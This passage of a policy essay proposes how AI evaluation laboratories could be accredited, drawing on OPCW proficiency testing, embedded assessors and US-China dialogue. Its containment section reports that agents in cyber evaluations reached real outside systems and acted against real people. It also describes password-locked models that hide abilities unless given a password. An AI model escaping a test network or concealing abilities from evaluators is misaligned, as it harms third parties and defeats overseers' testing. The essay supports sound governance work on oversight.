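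OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that their access can include model checkpoints, source code and training data. The arrangements are short. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* says Apollo's team of six has four months. Critics in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that the assessors had narrow assignments and no access to the company's internal messaging system. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work. At the start of December, both companies' programmes were still new and voluntary, and each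 company had its own terms.

Embedded evaluators mostly examine how a company trains, monitors and protects its models, so they don't replace a fixed capability test. But they could make such a test more reliable, for example by confirming that a model on the developer's computers has the hash given in the test report.

Even an assessor with good access may be unable to publish the evidence behind its findings. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate project from the embedding, that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder for others to check, but argued that publishing the details could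 help others speed up too. A licensing authority could respect that concern by reading the full evidence itself and publishing only the score and the method.

Reuters also reported that the companies had discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Such a rule would protect trade secrets but leave each developer with its own testers. Someone would then have to show that different teams got the same result from the same model.

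### Designated laboratories and proficiency tests

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, has long had to show that different laboratories' results agree. It relies largely on national laboratories, which it "designates" after testing their competence. They include laboratories in the United States, China and Russia. When OPCW inspectors send samples away for analysis, at least two designated laboratories must examine them.

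To be designated, a laboratory needs recognised accreditation, normally under ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories. It also needs three successive good results in the OPCW's proficiency tests, with at least two A grades and a B. In each test, one laboratory adds undisclosed chemicals to samples, the participants have 15 days to report what they find, and another laboratory evaluates their reports. A participant gets a lower grade if it misses a chemical and fails if it reports one that is not there. Designated laboratories must keep taking the tests to retain their status.

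An AI version could use models whose abilities the organisers already know. Researchers have trained "password-locked" models, which show a particular ability only when the prompt contains a password. The organisers would withhold the password, so a laboratory would have to bring out the ability through fine-tuning or better prompts. A second model would lack the ability, like a clean sample. If the first model completes 100 of 160 runs with the password but only 60 when a laboratory tests it without the password, the laboratory's elicitation methods are probably too weak for licensing work. A planted ability may be easier to find than one acquired in ordinary training, so the test would set only a minimum standard.

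A serious limitation of the chemical model is that the weights of an advanced AI model may be worth billions of dollars, whereas a soil sample has little commercial value. American and Chinese developers would not send their weights to laboratories in each other's countries. Running the test on the developer's computers would protect the weights but expose the secret tasks. A sealed site under joint supervision could protect both if only the result left it, but it would be expensive and is largely untried.

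Governments may still dispute results from competent laboratories. After the nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury in 2018, Russia's foreign minister said that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different chemical, BZ. The OPCW replied that its own laboratory had put a BZ precursor in a control sample to check the quality of the analysis. The control served its purpose, but it also produced a finding that a government could quote out of context. An AI protocol should make its use of control models public from the start.

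### Containment as a condition of accreditation

Unlike a chemical sample, an AI agent can break into computers while it is being tested. In 2026, agents in OpenAI's and Anthropic's cyber evaluations got into the real systems of outside organisations, according to Tom's Guide. Some of Anthropic's test environments were supposed to have no internet connection. Agents in an AISI evaluation also acted against real people and organisations. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents of "loss of control", according to ITPro. The courts have not yet decided the case.

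ISO/IEC 17025 mainly covers whether a laboratory is competent and impartial and produces valid results. Accreditation for AI tests should add rules on containment. Outside specialists would check the isolation of the test network before the first run, and a person with authority to stop the test would watch every run. If an agent escaped the test network, the laboratory would have to warn those affected at once and suspend similar tests until it had found the cause. It would also have to rerun its reference models after any change to the isolation, which might affect scores.

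A public register of auditors would be a lighter measure. California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, would create one where AI auditors enrol with a state agency and the public can report misconduct. A register is useful for showing who does the audits, but enrolment doesn't prove that an auditor can elicit a model's best performance or contain the model safely.

### Rival states

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (quoted in Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). The two countries are also setting up a channel for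 warning each other of serious AI incidents. That channel would be a sensible route for reporting a test in one country that reached systems in the other.

The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the talks, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Neither this promise nor Bessent's plan amounts to an agreed test. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", so a treaty body looks unlikely while he is in office.

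As a more modest first step, laboratories in both countries could run the same published test on the same model, one whose weights anyone can download, so neither side would have to reveal a secret. If their scores differed, they could work out which detail of the method was responsible, as the network's members did with Llama.

### Dividing the work

The best division of the six jobs depends on whether the control belongs to a group of allies or to a treaty between rivals.

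| Job | Regime of allied states | Treaty that includes the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the method | The network of institutes, advised by private evaluators | A technical committee with members from both sides |
| Holding secret tasks | One institute that runs no licensing tests | The treaty secretariat |
| Running tests | Accredited laboratories, chosen by the licensing authority | Two designated laboratories from rival states, at a sealed site |
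| Accrediting laboratories | National accreditation bodies, using the network's proficiency tests | The treaty secretariat |
| Revising editions | The network proposes and the states adopt | The committee proposes and the states adopt |
| Converting thresholds | The states | The states |

The allied version could start within a year or two, because most of the bodies already exist. The treaty version would take much longer. States negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention for many years before signing it in 1993, and it took effect only in 1997.

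In both versions, developers should pay a fee to the authority, which would pay the laboratory, so that no laboratory depends on pleasing the company it tests. Finding enough qualified people may be harder than finding the money. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI rely on as a handful of small groups. A licensing system would need them to test many more models, on a deadline.
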